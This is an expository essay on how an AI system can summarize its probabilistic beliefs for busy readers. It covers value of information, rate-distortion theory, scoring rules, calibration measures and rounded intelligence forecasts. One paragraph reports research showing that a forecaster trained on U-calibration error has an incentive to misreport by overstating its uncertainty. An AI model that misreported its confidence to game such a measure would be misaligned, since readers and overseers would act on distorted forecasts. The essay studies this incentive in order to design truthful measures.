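# How Much of Its Uncertainty an AI Should Convey to People with Limited Attention

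## Summarizing a belief for a busy reader

Advice from an AI system is usually a summary. The system may have a separate probability for every way a change could fail, while the person deciding about the change has time to read little more than "this change looks risky." Choosing how much of that uncertainty to convey, and in what form, is a problem of lossy compression, in which a short description replaces a long one and deliberately omits some detail. When a photograph is compressed, the aim is fairly clear, since the smaller file should look like the original. The aim is less clear for a belief, because someone acting on a forecast may need almost none of the detail or may need the exact digit that a summary rounds away.

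A *belief* here means the probabilities the AI assigns to the possible states of the world or the possible answers to a question. The *message* is what the person receives instead, such as a number, a label, a sentence, a report, or a prompt on a screen. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) applies compression theory to how knowledge passes from one learner to the next. It uses a similar setup, in which what the communicator believes plays the part of the original data, and what the recipient comes to believe is the compressed version.

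Four people supplied most of the ideas. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, introduced the mathematics of compression with a tolerated error in 1959, as *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recounts. Ronald Howard, a decision analyst at Stanford, showed in 1966 how to calculate what a piece of information is worth to someone making a decision. Howard and Matheson (1984) reprint his article in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Conversable Economist's *economics of information overload thoughts from herb simon* (2015) quotes his essay at length. The economist Christopher Sims applied Shannon's theory to human limits. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) studied what follows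 if actions can depend on observations only through a channel of finite capacity.

### One probability and two readers

Suppose an AI reviews each change to a piece of software before release and gives a probability that the change is faulty. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the probability is always 0.01, 0.05, 0.20 or 0.60, each equally likely. Suppose also that the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning they match how often faults occur. For example, one in five of the changes given a probability of 0.20 is faulty.

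Reader A looks after a system where faults are much worse than delays. A loses 100 by shipping a faulty change, 10 by holding back a sound one, and nothing otherwise. If the probability of a fault is p, the expected loss is 100p from shipping and 10(1 − p) from holding. These are equal at p = 1/11, or about 0.09. That is A's *decision threshold*, the probability at which the best action changes. Reader B loses 10 from either mistake, so B compares 10p with 10(1 − p) and has a threshold of 1/2.

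| Probability of a fault | A ships | A holds | B ships | B holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.20 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.60 | 60 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

With no message, A knows only the average of the four probabilities, 0.86/4 = 0.215. Shipping everything would cost an average of 21.5 per change and holding everything would cost 10 × 0.785 = 7.85, so A holds everything. With the full belief, A ships the changes at 0.01 and 0.05 and holds those at 0.20 and 0.60. The expected costs are 1, 5, 8 and 4, which average 4.5.

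Suppose A sees only a label instead of the number, "low" for 0.01 or 0.05 and "high" for 0.20 or 0.60. A "low" change has an average fault probability of 0.03, so A ships it at an expected cost of 3. A "high" change averages 0.40, so A holds it at an expected cost of 6. The mean of the two costs is 4.5, the same as when A saw the number. A now gets one of two possible messages instead of one of four, but is no worse off because both probabilities under each label fall on the same side of A's threshold.

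The same label is useless to B. With no message, B ships every change, at an average cost of 10 × 0.215 = 2.15. With the full belief, B ships at the three lower probabilities and holds at 0.60, for costs of 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 4, which average 1.65. With A's label, B ships the "low" changes at an average cost of 0.3. B also ships the "high" ones, because their average probability of 0.40 is below one half, at an average cost of 4. The overall average is 2.15, the same as with no message.

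The label that suits B, which is also true and has only two values, separates 0.60 from the other three probabilities. Those three average 0.26/3, or about 0.087. B ships those changes at an expected cost of 0.87 each and holds the 0.60s at 4, for an overall expected cost of (3 × 0.87 + 4)/4 = 1.65. The same label works badly for A. Because 0.087 is just under A's threshold of 0.091, A ships everything but the 0.60s, even the 0.20s, at an average expected cost of 8.67. A's overall expected cost is (3 × 8.67 + 4)/4 = 7.5, hardly better than with no message.

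### What a message is worth

The *value of information* in a message is how much receiving it before deciding improves the reader's expected outcome, if the reader uses it well. For A, the full belief and the low/high label are each worth 7.85 − 4.5 = 3.35, while B's label is worth 0.35. For B, the full belief and B's label are each worth 0.5, and A's label is worth nothing. The complementary *decision loss* is how much worse the reader's expected outcome is with the message than with the full belief. A's decision loss under B's label is 7.5 − 4.5 = 3.

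*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses this definition for AI advice and explains that the value can never fall below zero because the decision-maker can always ignore the signal and take the action they would have taken anyway. But this guarantee holds only on average, so a true summary can be worth having and still do harm, as B's label does a quarter of the time. When A receives the label and the underlying probability is 0.20, A switches from holding to shipping and the expected cost rises from 8 to 20. A gains 8.9 at 0.01, gains 4.5 at 0.05, loses 12 at 0.20 and sees no change at 0.60, which average to the 0.35.

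Howard wanted such a measure because Shannon's leaves out consequences. If losing all one's assets in the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, Howard wrote, then news of either event carries the same amount of information. The 1966 article gives the example of a company bidding for a contract. The company's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere from 0 to 2. Without more information, the best bid is 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its exact cost would raise that profit by only 1/96, so the company should pay a cost accountant no more than that. Learning the rival bid would raise it by 27/96, twenty-seven times as much, although the two uncertainties are of similar size.

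All these calculations assume that a reader cares only about average cost. For readers who mind risk, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* notes that people also define the value of information as either the gain in expected utility or the most the reader should pay for the information.

Against the value stands the *attention cost*, the time and effort that the person spends on reading the message and using it. What remains is the message's net worth:

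net worth = value of information − attention cost

The recipient bears most of the cost of information, as Simon argued in the passages that Conversable Economist collects. To make the point, he asked friends to work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including their reading time. Suppose that reading a one-word label subtracts 0.1 from either reader's gain, in the units of the example, and that reading a page setting out the probability and its grounds subtracts 1. A nets 3.25 from the low/high label and 2.35 from the page. B nets 0.4 from B's own label and −0.5 from the page, so B does better not to read the page. These deductions are invented, and they favor the label in one respect, because a bare "0.20" takes no longer to read than "high". A label does save time when the belief covers dozens of possible faults, or when the number comes with an argument that the reader has to follow.

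A flat subtraction is also too simple where time presses. Horvitz and Barry (2013), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, a paper that dates from 1995, treated the case of flight engineers at NASA's Mission Control Center, who watched over the Space Shuttle's thrusters. An engineer who sees a problem during a burn must continue it, halt it or redirect fuel. Continuing can destroy the engines or the whole Shuttle, and halting too early can force a ditching in the ocean. Horvitz and Barry compute the best action given all the sensor data, then the action that an expert would choose from the part on display, and score both with the probabilities that all the data support. The value of revealing one more piece of evidence e, on top of the evidence E already on the screen, is

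value of revealing e = EU(best action given E and e) − EU(best action given E)

where EU is expected utility. If the action stays the same, this is zero, however interesting the evidence. To include attention, they make the utility of every outcome depend on the delay that reading causes. The cost of reading then shows up in the result of the action itself, and the best action may change while the engineer is still looking at the screen. One use that they propose is to search for the smallest set of evidence that still leads to the best action and to leave everything else available on request.

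The same calculation applies to interruptions. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013) defines the value of an alert about a new email as the loss it prevents by reaching the user now rather than when they would have checked the inbox unprompted. The system should send the alert only if this value exceeds the expected cost of the interruption, which depends on what the user is probably doing.

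Each of these calculations assumes that the reader uses the message well. People may misread it, and *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) proves that even a rational reader can make worse decisions after AI advice if the advice changes how much further information they collect.

### Counting what the message carries

Unlike its value, the amount of information in a message doesn't depend on the reader's decision. It is measured in *bits*. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Two such questions pick out one of four equally likely numbers, so the AI's belief in the example has an *entropy* of 2 bits. This entropy measures how uncertain an outsider is about which probability the AI will give, not how uncertain the AI is about the fault. In general, the entropy H(X) of a quantity X is the average of −log₂ of the probability of the value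 that X takes.

*Mutual information* measures how much of this uncertainty a message removes. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, give the standard definition, which for a belief X and a message M reads

I(X; M) = H(X) − H(X | M)

where H(X | M) is the uncertainty about the belief that remains, on average, once the message has arrived. After A's label two equally likely values remain, which is 1 bit, so the label carries 2 − 1 = 1 bit. After B's label nothing remains one time in four, and three equally likely values remain the other three times, which is log₂ 3 or 1.58 bits. The average remainder is 1.19 bits and the label carries 0.81. This quantity is the message's *rate*.

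*Distortion* is a number for what goes missing: a function d(x, m) that gives the penalty when message m stands in for belief x. Someone has to choose it. Once they have, the *rate–distortion function* gives the fewest bits that a message must carry about the belief, on average, if the average distortion is to be no more than D:

R(D) = the minimum of I(X; M), subject to E[d(X, M)] ≤ D

The minimum is taken over every rule for turning beliefs into messages, including rules that involve chance. The function never rises as D grows, because a looser tolerance never makes the task harder. It is also convex, steep where the tolerance is tight and flat where it is loose. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026), a model of consumers with limited capacity, attributes this to the easy reductions in error coming first, so that each further gain in fidelity requires more rate than the last. For a quantity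 that follows a bell curve with variance σ², and squared error as the distortion, the function is ½ log₂(σ²/D) for any D up to σ², and halving D always adds half a bit.

Squared error is the usual choice for signals, and in the software example it picks the wrong label for A. Let the message stand for the average probability of its group. B's label then has a mean squared error of about 0.005, and the low/high label one of about 0.020, four times as much, mainly because it lumps 0.60 together with 0.20. By that measure B's label is the more faithful summary, and it leaves A paying 7.5 instead of 4.5. Taking the reader's decision loss as the distortion gives a different ranking for each reader:

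| Message | Rate in bits | A's decision loss | B's decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.35 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 apart from the rest | 0.81 | 1.13 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 apart from the rest (B's label) | 0.81 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 0.01 and 0.05 apart from 0.20 and 0.60 (A's label) | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Three groups: 0.01 or 0.05, 0.20, 0.60 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Full belief | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the labels carry the same 0.81 bits, but reader A loses almost three times as much with one as with the other. The three-group label works for both readers and saves half a bit by not distinguishing 0.01 from 0.05, a difference that matters to neither of them. The sender must know both readers' thresholds to design this label. A sender who doesn't know what the readers will decide needs some other measure of distortion.

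### The bits that identify the best action

For A, shipping is the best action half the time and holding is best the other half, so naming the best action takes 1 bit. For B, shipping is best three times in four, so naming the best action takes 0.81 bits. These are also the rates of the two labels that cause their readers no loss, which is an instance of a general result.

The result comes from research on sequential decisions, where a program chooses among actions again and again while it learns which of them pay. Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, take the rate–distortion function and put decisions into it. The thing to compress is everything unknown about the environment. The "message" is an action. The distortion is regret, the shortfall in reward compared with the best action, which plays the part of decision loss. R(D) is then the least information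 about the environment that allows someone to act within D of the best, on average. Since one permitted rule is simply to name the best action A*, it follows that

R(D) ≤ H(A*)

for every tolerance D. The bits that a decision needs never exceed the entropy of the best action, however rich the belief behind it. And Arumugam and Van Roy draw the further consequence that an action which is merely good enough never needs more bits than the best one.

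Choosing an action can require far less information than identifying the environment. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021) observe in *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* that identifying a complex environment may require infinite information. The choice to be made within it may still be between just two buttons. Settling for less than the best option reduces the information needed further. Russo and Van Roy consider a long list of options with rewards anywhere between 0 and 1. Naming the best of a million equally promising options takes about 20 bits, and the number grows with the list. By their formula, naming the first option within 0.1 of the best takes about 4.7 bits, even if the list is endless.

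They also give an example involving people, which they call somewhat artificial. A military outpost has weather readings and full transcripts of intercepted enemy messages, and a distant command center has to issue orders. The outpost needs to send only what is both surprising and important to the orders, so it uses no bits on anything the command center could have predicted or anything that wouldn't change the orders.

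Over time the reduction can be larger still, because best actions often change more slowly than the facts. Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, simulate a test of two versions of a product. Shocks that hit both versions alike make each version's performance fluctuate widely, but the better version changes only five times in 1,000 periods. An observer reporting performance would have to send new numbers every period. Given that there are five switches, reporting which version is better throughout the run takes about 44 bits in total: 43 to place the switches and one to name the version that starts ahead. Min and Russo state that a decision-maker can recover the whole sequence of best actions if and only if the observer sends more bits per period than the sequence's entropy rate, which is its average new uncertainty per period.

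These theorems are about long sequences and ideal codes. Min and Russo's limit holds as the number of periods goes to infinity, and *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* states the classical theorem that codes can come arbitrarily close to R(D) if the blocks of data are long enough. But a person reads one message at a time. B's label carries 0.81 bits, and a computer could pack a thousand of them into little more than 811 binary digits, but B still reads one of two words each time and saves no effort. Averaging over many cases also allows trade-offs that a single case does not. A could get the low/high label for two of every three changes and decide on the third without a message. This would keep the average loss to about 1.1 at a rate of 0.67 bits, while the label that sets 0.01 apart needs 0.81 bits for about the same loss.

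The theory also assumes that every bit is equally hard to send or receive, which Russo and Van Roy name as a key feature behind its sharp results. Sims applies that assumption to people in *Rational inattention and monetary economics* when he treats their processing capacity as finite in Shannon's sense, which makes the bit the unit of attention. But reading time need not be proportional to bits, because a familiar word and an unfamiliar chart can carry the same number of bits and take very different amounts of effort. So R(D) gives the minimum information that must reach the reader, but measuring how much attention that takes requires observing actual readers.

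## One probability sent to readers with different decisions

A weather service publishes one chance of rain for farmers, cyclists and people planning weddings, without knowing what any of them will decide. An AI that estimates the probability that a software change will fail is in the same position when people outside the team that asked for the estimate use it. Research on scoring forecasts offers several measures of distortion for this situation, and the common ones are decision losses averaged over an assumed population of readers.

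### Decisions as scoring rules

A scoring rule takes a forecast and an outcome and returns a penalty. It is a *proper scoring rule* if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they actually believe. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

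Any decision problem yields a proper scoring rule in which the penalty is the loss of a reader who takes the forecast at face value and acts on it. For reader A of the software example, the penalty is the loss from shipping if the forecast is below A's threshold of 1/11, and the loss from holding if it is above. This rule is proper because, if the true probability is p, no other forecast can lead A to a better action than p does. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, use this link to turn a question about unknown readers into one about scoring rules. Conversely, Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, point out that every proper scoring rule gives the payoffs of some decision problem, even if the only decision is which number to report.

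A reader with two actions has one threshold, and the reader's payoff from the best action, plotted against the probability, consists of two straight lines that meet there. Hence the name *V-shaped* for the corresponding rules. Take a reader with threshold v who loses 1 − v by shipping a faulty change and v by holding a sound one, so that the two mistakes together cost 1. If the belief is p and the reader acts on q instead, the expected loss is

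|p − v| if v lies between p and q, and 0 otherwise

Reader A is this reader with v = 1/11 and everything multiplied by 110. Reader B is this reader with v = 1/2 and everything multiplied by 20.

A reader with more than two actions can be treated as a combination of two-action readers. For example, someone who can ship, release to a few users first, or hold has two thresholds, and their payoff curve bends at each. Kleinberg and colleagues show that such a curve is a weighted sum of V-shaped curves, plus a straight line that doesn't affect the choice of action. Smooth curves are limits of such sums. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the weights add up to at most 2. No such reader's regret from following a series of forecasts can therefore exceed twice the highest regret among readers with V-shaped curves, so checking one threshold at a time is nearly enough to bound every reader's regret.

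### The loss from a true but coarse message

Write L(q; p) for the expected penalty from acting on q when the probability is p, and H(p) for L(p; p), the lowest penalty that anyone can expect at p. The loss from acting on the wrong number is the *divergence*

D(p, q) = L(q; p) − H(p)

L(q; p) is a straight line in p, tangent to the curve H at q, so the divergence is the gap at p between the line and the curve. Such a gap is called a Bregman divergence.

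*Coarsening* replaces a detailed signal with fewer categories, each of them true. Suppose that one category covers several beliefs whose mean is m. The average of L(q; p) over the category is just L(q; m), since the line is straight, and properness makes q = m the best choice. So the mean is the right number to act on under every proper rule at once. What the category loses is

average of D(p, m) = H(m) − average of H(p)

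The average of this over all the categories is the loss from the message as a whole.

For the Brier score, H(p) is p(1 − p) and the divergence is (p − q)², so the loss is the variance within categories. Integrating the V-shaped loss |p − v| over every v between p and q gives half of (p − q)². Squared error is therefore twice the average decision loss of readers whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and whose combined stakes are all equal. Choosing the Brier score implicitly assumes readers like these.

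*Log loss* penalizes a forecast by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, H(p) is the entropy of the outcome in bits, and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, as Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, note in their survey. Let X be the belief, M the message and Y the outcome, faulty or sound. The loss is then

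H(Y | M) − H(Y | X) = I(X; Y) − I(M; Y)

which is the information about the outcome that the belief had and the message gives up. The corresponding crowd has more readers at the extremes. Its weight at threshold v is proportional to 1/(v(1 − v)), so a threshold of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as one of 0.5.

With log loss as the distortion, the rate–distortion problem becomes the *information bottleneck*, which minimizes the information the message carries about the belief, I(X; M), while keeping the information it carries about the outcome, I(M; Y), above some level. The problem does not involve actions or payoffs, so it is convenient when the reader is unknown.

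### Three measures on the four beliefs

The table shows these measures for the software example, where the belief is 0.01, 0.05, 0.20 or 0.60 with equal probability. The last column gives the average loss for the V-shaped reader who loses most on average, as a share of the loss from that reader's worse mistake.

| Message | Squared error | Log loss in bits | Worst V-shaped reader |
|---|---|---|---|
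| None | 0.0544 | 0.236 | 0.123 |
| 0.01 apart from the rest | 0.0404 | 0.150 | 0.110 |
| A's label (0.01 and 0.05 apart from 0.20 and 0.60) | 0.0202 | 0.068 | 0.083 |
| B's label (0.60 apart from the rest) | 0.0050 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Three groups: 0.01 or 0.05, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.0002 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

B's label scores better than A's under log loss and the worst-case measure, as it does under squared error. The margin is narrower under log loss, a factor of less than 1.5, because log loss gives more weight to low thresholds, where B's label does badly. A's label is also worse on both information bottleneck criteria, since it carries more information about the belief (1 bit against 0.81) and less about the outcome (0.168 bits against 0.189). Yet reader A loses 3.0 per change when given B's label.

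The two labels harm different readers. A's label does almost no harm except to readers with thresholds between 0.20 and 0.60, a wide range that counts heavily if thresholds are spread evenly. About nine-tenths of the squared error of B's label comes from thresholds between 0.05 and 0.20. This range is narrow, but it includes A, whose threshold of 0.091 is very close to 0.087, where B's label does the most harm. The worst-case column also understates the problem, because it rescales every reader's worse mistake to 1 even though A's is ten times B's. When the people with low thresholds also have the most to lose, as seems likely wherever failures are catastrophic, a measure that treats all stakes as equal will favor the wrong message.

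### A guarantee for every reader

A sender who can't describe its readers may still want an upper bound on the harm. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the belief is p, and the reader acts on q, where p and q can be distributions over any number of outcomes. Their *total variation distance*, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. For a yes-or-no outcome, TV is |p − q|. Changing the distribution from p to q changes the expected payoff of a fixed action by at most TV.

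The argument compares the best action for p with the best action for q. Under q the second is at least as good. Moving from q to p can raise the payoff of the first by at most TV and lower that of the second by at most TV. So

loss ≤ 2·TV(p, q) ≤ √(2·KL(p, q))

The second step is Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that TV is at most √(KL/2), with KL measured in natural logarithms (one bit is 0.693 of these units). The bound extends to averages, so if a message omits I units of information about the outcome, any reader with payoffs between 0 and 1 loses at most √(2I) on average, whatever the decision.

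The factor of 2 is necessary. Gopalan and Hu describe a forecaster who always announces 1/2 when the true probability is 1/2 + ε. A reader who scores 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one is indifferent at 1/2, and may pick the less likely outcome every time. The reader's expected score per guess is then 2ε lower than if they had picked the more likely outcome.

The guarantee is usually very loose. Reader A's losses run up to 100, so A's version of the bound is 100 times as large. For B's label, total variation limits A's loss to 11.3 and the KL bound limits it to 25.4, while the true loss is 3.0. For A's own label, the limits are 22 and 30.6, and the true loss is zero. None of these four limits is informative for A, because they all exceed the 3.35 that A would lose by getting no message.

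The general bound is loose partly because an error matters only when it moves the forecast across a reader's threshold. In Gopalan and Hu's second example, every forecast is too high by ε, and the forecasts are spread evenly from ε to 1. With ε = 0.05, the general bound allows a loss of 0.10. But a reader decides wrongly only when the forecast is within 0.05 of their threshold, so the expected loss is at most ε²/(1 − ε), or about 0.0026.

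### Trusting a forecaster over many rounds

So far the numbers sent have been true, but a real forecaster's may be wrong, and a good Brier score doesn't assure readers that they can safely trust them. Kleinberg and colleagues consider a long series in which half the events happen. One forecaster always announces certainty, 0 or 1, and is right 80 percent of the time. Its average Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 from announcing 1/2 every time. Suppose a reader with a threshold of 0.1 gains 0.9 from a correct bet that the event will happen and loses 0.1 from an incorrect one, while a bet against the event gains 0.1 or loses 0.9. Following the confident forecaster earns this reader 0.3 per round. Following the constant 1/2 earns 0.4, because the reader then bets on the event every time and never misses one. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that under any bounded scoring rule, some forecaster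 scores no worse than the base rate and still serves some reader badly.

They measure *U-calibration error*, the greatest regret of any reader with payoffs between −1 and 1. A reader's regret is the total payoff they would have gained by acting on the overall frequency of the event in every round, minus what they gained by following the forecasts. They also give a forecasting method that keeps the expected error to the order of √T after T rounds, even if an adversary picks the outcomes, so the regret per round shrinks toward zero. The method draws each forecast at random from around the frequency so far, with the spread set so that every V-shaped reader chooses actions with the same probabilities as Hedge, a well-known learning algorithm, would have used for that reader's payoffs. Ordinary calibration error, the average gap between forecasts and frequencies, can't fall as fast. Its total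 must grow at least as fast as T to the power 0.54, according to the bounds that Gopalan and Hu collect.

The benchmark is low, though, because a reader meets it by doing only as well as someone who gets no message and knows the base rate. Hu and Wu give the example of a forecaster who announces 1/4 before events that never happen and 3/4 before events that always do. This forecaster's U-calibration error is zero, yet a reader who acts on any probability above 0.2 will act on every forecast of 1/4 and be wrong each time.

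Their own measure, *Calibration Decision Loss*, compares the forecasts with corrected versions of themselves. For a fixed decision, it is the average payoff that the reader would gain if every announced number were replaced by the frequency that actually followed it. The worst case over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1 is the Calibration Decision Loss, and it is zero only if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. If ECE is the average calibration error, then

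ECE² ≤ Calibration Decision Loss ≤ 2·ECE

The upper limit is again the total variation bound. The loss for one reader may be far smaller than either limit. In Hu and Wu's example, it rains on 20 percent of the days with a forecast of 0.4 and on 80 percent of those with a forecast of 0.6. The calibration error is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella above 0.5 loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts to 0.2 and 0.8 would not change the decision. Someone with a threshold of 0.3 does lose, by carrying an umbrella on the 0.4 days, when it rains only 20 percent of the time. Hu and Wu give an algorithm whose expected loss per round, over T rounds, shrinks about as fast as (log T)/√T, which is close to the best possible. The guarantee holds for all bounded decisions at once.

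Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, show that a forecaster who wants a low U-calibration error can have reason to announce more uncertainty than they have. This matters if anyone trains a system on the measure. They prove that no measure can limit every reader's regret, give a small error to someone who forecasts fair coins at 50 percent, and avoid giving forecasters a large incentive to misreport. Their remedy, *step calibration*, adds up outcomes minus forecasts over all forecasts below a cutoff, and uses the cutoff with the largest total error. A version computed on random subsets of the rounds is approximately truthful, provided that the true probabilities contain a little random noise.

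The other difficulty is that a tiny change in a forecast can reverse a decision if it crosses the reader's threshold. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) gives an example in which the forecast is 50.01 percent on half the days, when it never rains, and 49.99 percent on the other half, when it always does. Changing each forecast by a hundredth of a percentage point would make them perfectly calibrated, so they score almost perfectly on measures that tolerate small errors. Yet a reader who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 50 percent would carry it on exactly the dry days. Hartline and colleagues show that adding random noise to forecasts that are within ε of calibrated ones reduces the worst decision loss to the order of √ε, and that no such repair can do better in general. In this example, rounding to 50 percent would also protect the reader,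 but it would hide a pattern that predicts the rain perfectly.

### Wrong numbers and missing detail

Neither U-calibration error nor Calibration Decision Loss captures that loss. Both measure the harm from trusting wrong probabilities, and a coarse message can avoid that harm and still be nearly useless. Gopalan and Hu observe that a forecaster who always announces the average is perfectly calibrated. In the software example, B's label with its category means attached (0.087 and 0.60) has a Calibration Decision Loss of zero, but A still loses 3.0 per change by using it.

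Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, give the accounting that keeps the two faults apart. Every proper score splits into a calibration part, for how far the announced numbers are from the frequencies, and a refinement part, for how well the forecasts sort the cases into groups. For a reader who could have had a more detailed signal as well, the total regret splits in the same way:

total regret = harm from trusting the forecast + decision value left unused

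Suppose B's label mistakenly shows 0.20 for the larger group instead of 0.087. A then holds every change, and the average loss is 7.85. With the correct number, A could have reduced it to 7.5, and with the full belief, to 4.5. Correcting the number would therefore remove only 0.35 of the total regret of 3.35. The other 3.0 comes from the label's coarseness.

Foster and Hart also show that calibration and refinement behave differently when the reader changes. A procedure whose calibration error vanishes under the Brier score is safe for every bounded reader to trust. Refinement has no such guarantee. In their example, five of ten events happen. One forecaster gives a probability of 0.2 for five events and 0.8 for the other five. A second gives 0.5 for six events and is certain, and correct, about the other four. Both are perfectly calibrated, so neither has an error that anyone could correct,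 and which one is better depends on the reader. The second has the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16, but the spherical score, another common rule, favors the first. Someone who bets on the likelier outcome wins eight times out of ten with the first forecaster and seven with the second, while a reader who acts only when nearly certain would prefer the second.

### Choosing the measure

If the sender knows the reader's decision, it should measure distortion by the decision loss, which is the divergence of the scoring rule that the decision induces.

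If the sender knows only a range of thresholds, the natural measure is the V-shaped loss averaged over that range, with more weight on thresholds that have more readers or higher stakes. Suppose thresholds are equally likely to be anywhere between 0.05 and 0.20, and the losses from each reader's two possible mistakes add up to 1. Then A's label has no loss, and B's has an average loss of 0.015. For thresholds between 0.20 and 0.60, B's label has no loss and A's does. When the whole range fits between two neighboring beliefs, a two-word message is enough for every reader in it.

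The worst V-shaped loss gives an unknown reader the most direct protection, provided that payoffs are on a similar scale. Log loss is easier to apply when there are many possible outcomes, but its guarantee is weak. Squared error is reasonable only if thresholds are plausibly spread across the whole range. Calibration Decision Loss belongs alongside any of them, to check whether the numbers are safe to trust. None of these measures can make a coarse message safe for everybody. Whenever a category merges two different beliefs, its mean lies between them, and a reader whose threshold falls between the mean and either belief will sometimes take the wrong action.

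## Geopolitical forecasts rounded into words

In 1961, President Kennedy was deciding whether to let Cuban exiles land at the Bay of Pigs and try to overthrow Fidel Castro. He asked his most senior military advisers, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to assess the plan. Among themselves, they put the chance of success at about 30 percent, but in their written report to Kennedy, they said the plan had "a fair chance of success." Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, later explained that they thought readers would take this to mean "not too good." Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favorable.

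Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) retell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. The phrase was both ambiguous and coarse. Even if Kennedy had known exactly which probabilities the Joint Chiefs would call "fair," he could not have told whether they meant 30 percent or another number in that range. Friedman and colleagues measured the loss caused by coarseness alone.

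### Rescoring 888,328 forecasts

Friedman and colleagues used data from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people made 888,328 percentage forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 100 percent into equal categories and moved each forecast to the midpoint of its category. With three categories, for example, a forecast of 90 percent becomes 83.3 percent. They then compared the Brier scores before and after this rounding.

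The numbers of categories match ways that intelligence reports express uncertainty. Phrases such as "we assess" imply only that a statement is probably true, which makes two categories. Low, moderate and high confidence make three, and a word scale from "remote" to "almost certain" makes seven. Friedman and colleagues also tested the official US word scale of 2015, whose seven categories differ in width. "Almost certain" covers 95 to 99 percent, "very likely" 80 to 95, "likely" 55 to 80, and "even chance" 45 to 55. The three categories for unlikely events mirror the first three.

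The table gives the mean percentage by which rounding worsened the Brier score, with the median in parentheses. Superforecasters are the top 2 percent of performers each year.

| Forecasters | Mean score before rounding | 2 categories | 3 categories | 7 equal categories | Official 2015 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 31.4 (22.1) | 11.8 (7.3) | 1.9 (1.2) | 0.7 (0.9) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 15.0 (9.9) | 5.9 (3.6) | 0.5 (0.2) | 0.5 (0.6) |
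| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 48.6 (30.1) | 17.8 (11.0) | 3.3 (2.4) | 0.8 (0.9) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 562.0 (141.7) | 236.1 (54.7) | 40.4 (10.2) | 6.1 (1.7) |

Most forecasters lose very little accuracy when their forecasts are rounded to a scale of seven words, but they lose a lot when the scale has only two. The best forecasters lose far more than anyone else on every scale.

### Why the best forecasters lose most

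Friedman and colleagues got the 562 percent by calculating the percentage change in the superforecasters' score on each question and then averaging those changes. It can't be the rise in the average score, because that would take the score from 0.093 to about 0.62. With two categories, every forecast becomes 25 or 75 percent, so the worst possible score is 0.75², or 0.56. If a group gives a 2 percent chance to something that doesn't happen, its score is 0.0004. Rounding to 25 percent makes the score 0.0625, which is 156 times as large. A few questions like this can account for most of the mean, so the medians are a better guide to the typical question.

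Even the medians are percentages of small starting Brier scores. If calibrated forecasts of 2 percent and 48 percent are both rounded to 25 percent, the midpoint of the lower half of the scale, each moves 23 points, which adds 0.23², or about 0.053, to its expected Brier score. The 2 percent forecast started with an expected score of 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.020, so its score rises by 270 percent. The 48 percent forecast started at about 0.25, so its score rises by 21 percent.

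The larger percentage does reflect a real difference for some readers. Reader A in the software example, whose decision threshold is 9 percent, would ship a change with a 2 percent chance of a fault, at an expected loss of 2. If that 2 percent were rounded to 25, A would hold the change, at an expected loss of 9.8. Rounding 48 percent to 25 would not change either A's or B's decision.

Skill matters as well as arithmetic. Suppose that events given a probability p actually happen with frequency c. Replacing p by q changes the expected Brier score by

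(q − c)² − (p − c)²

which is negative, an improvement, whenever q is closer to c than p was. Someone who says 2 percent about events that happen 10 percent of the time gains from rounding to 7.1 percent, the midpoint of the lowest of seven categories. Rounding can therefore hide overconfidence as well as knowledge. In the lowest and highest of the seven categories, it improved the median score of forecasters as a whole by 0.5 percent but worsened that of superforecasters by 32.2 percent. In the middle category, superforecasters lost only 1.0 percent at the median.

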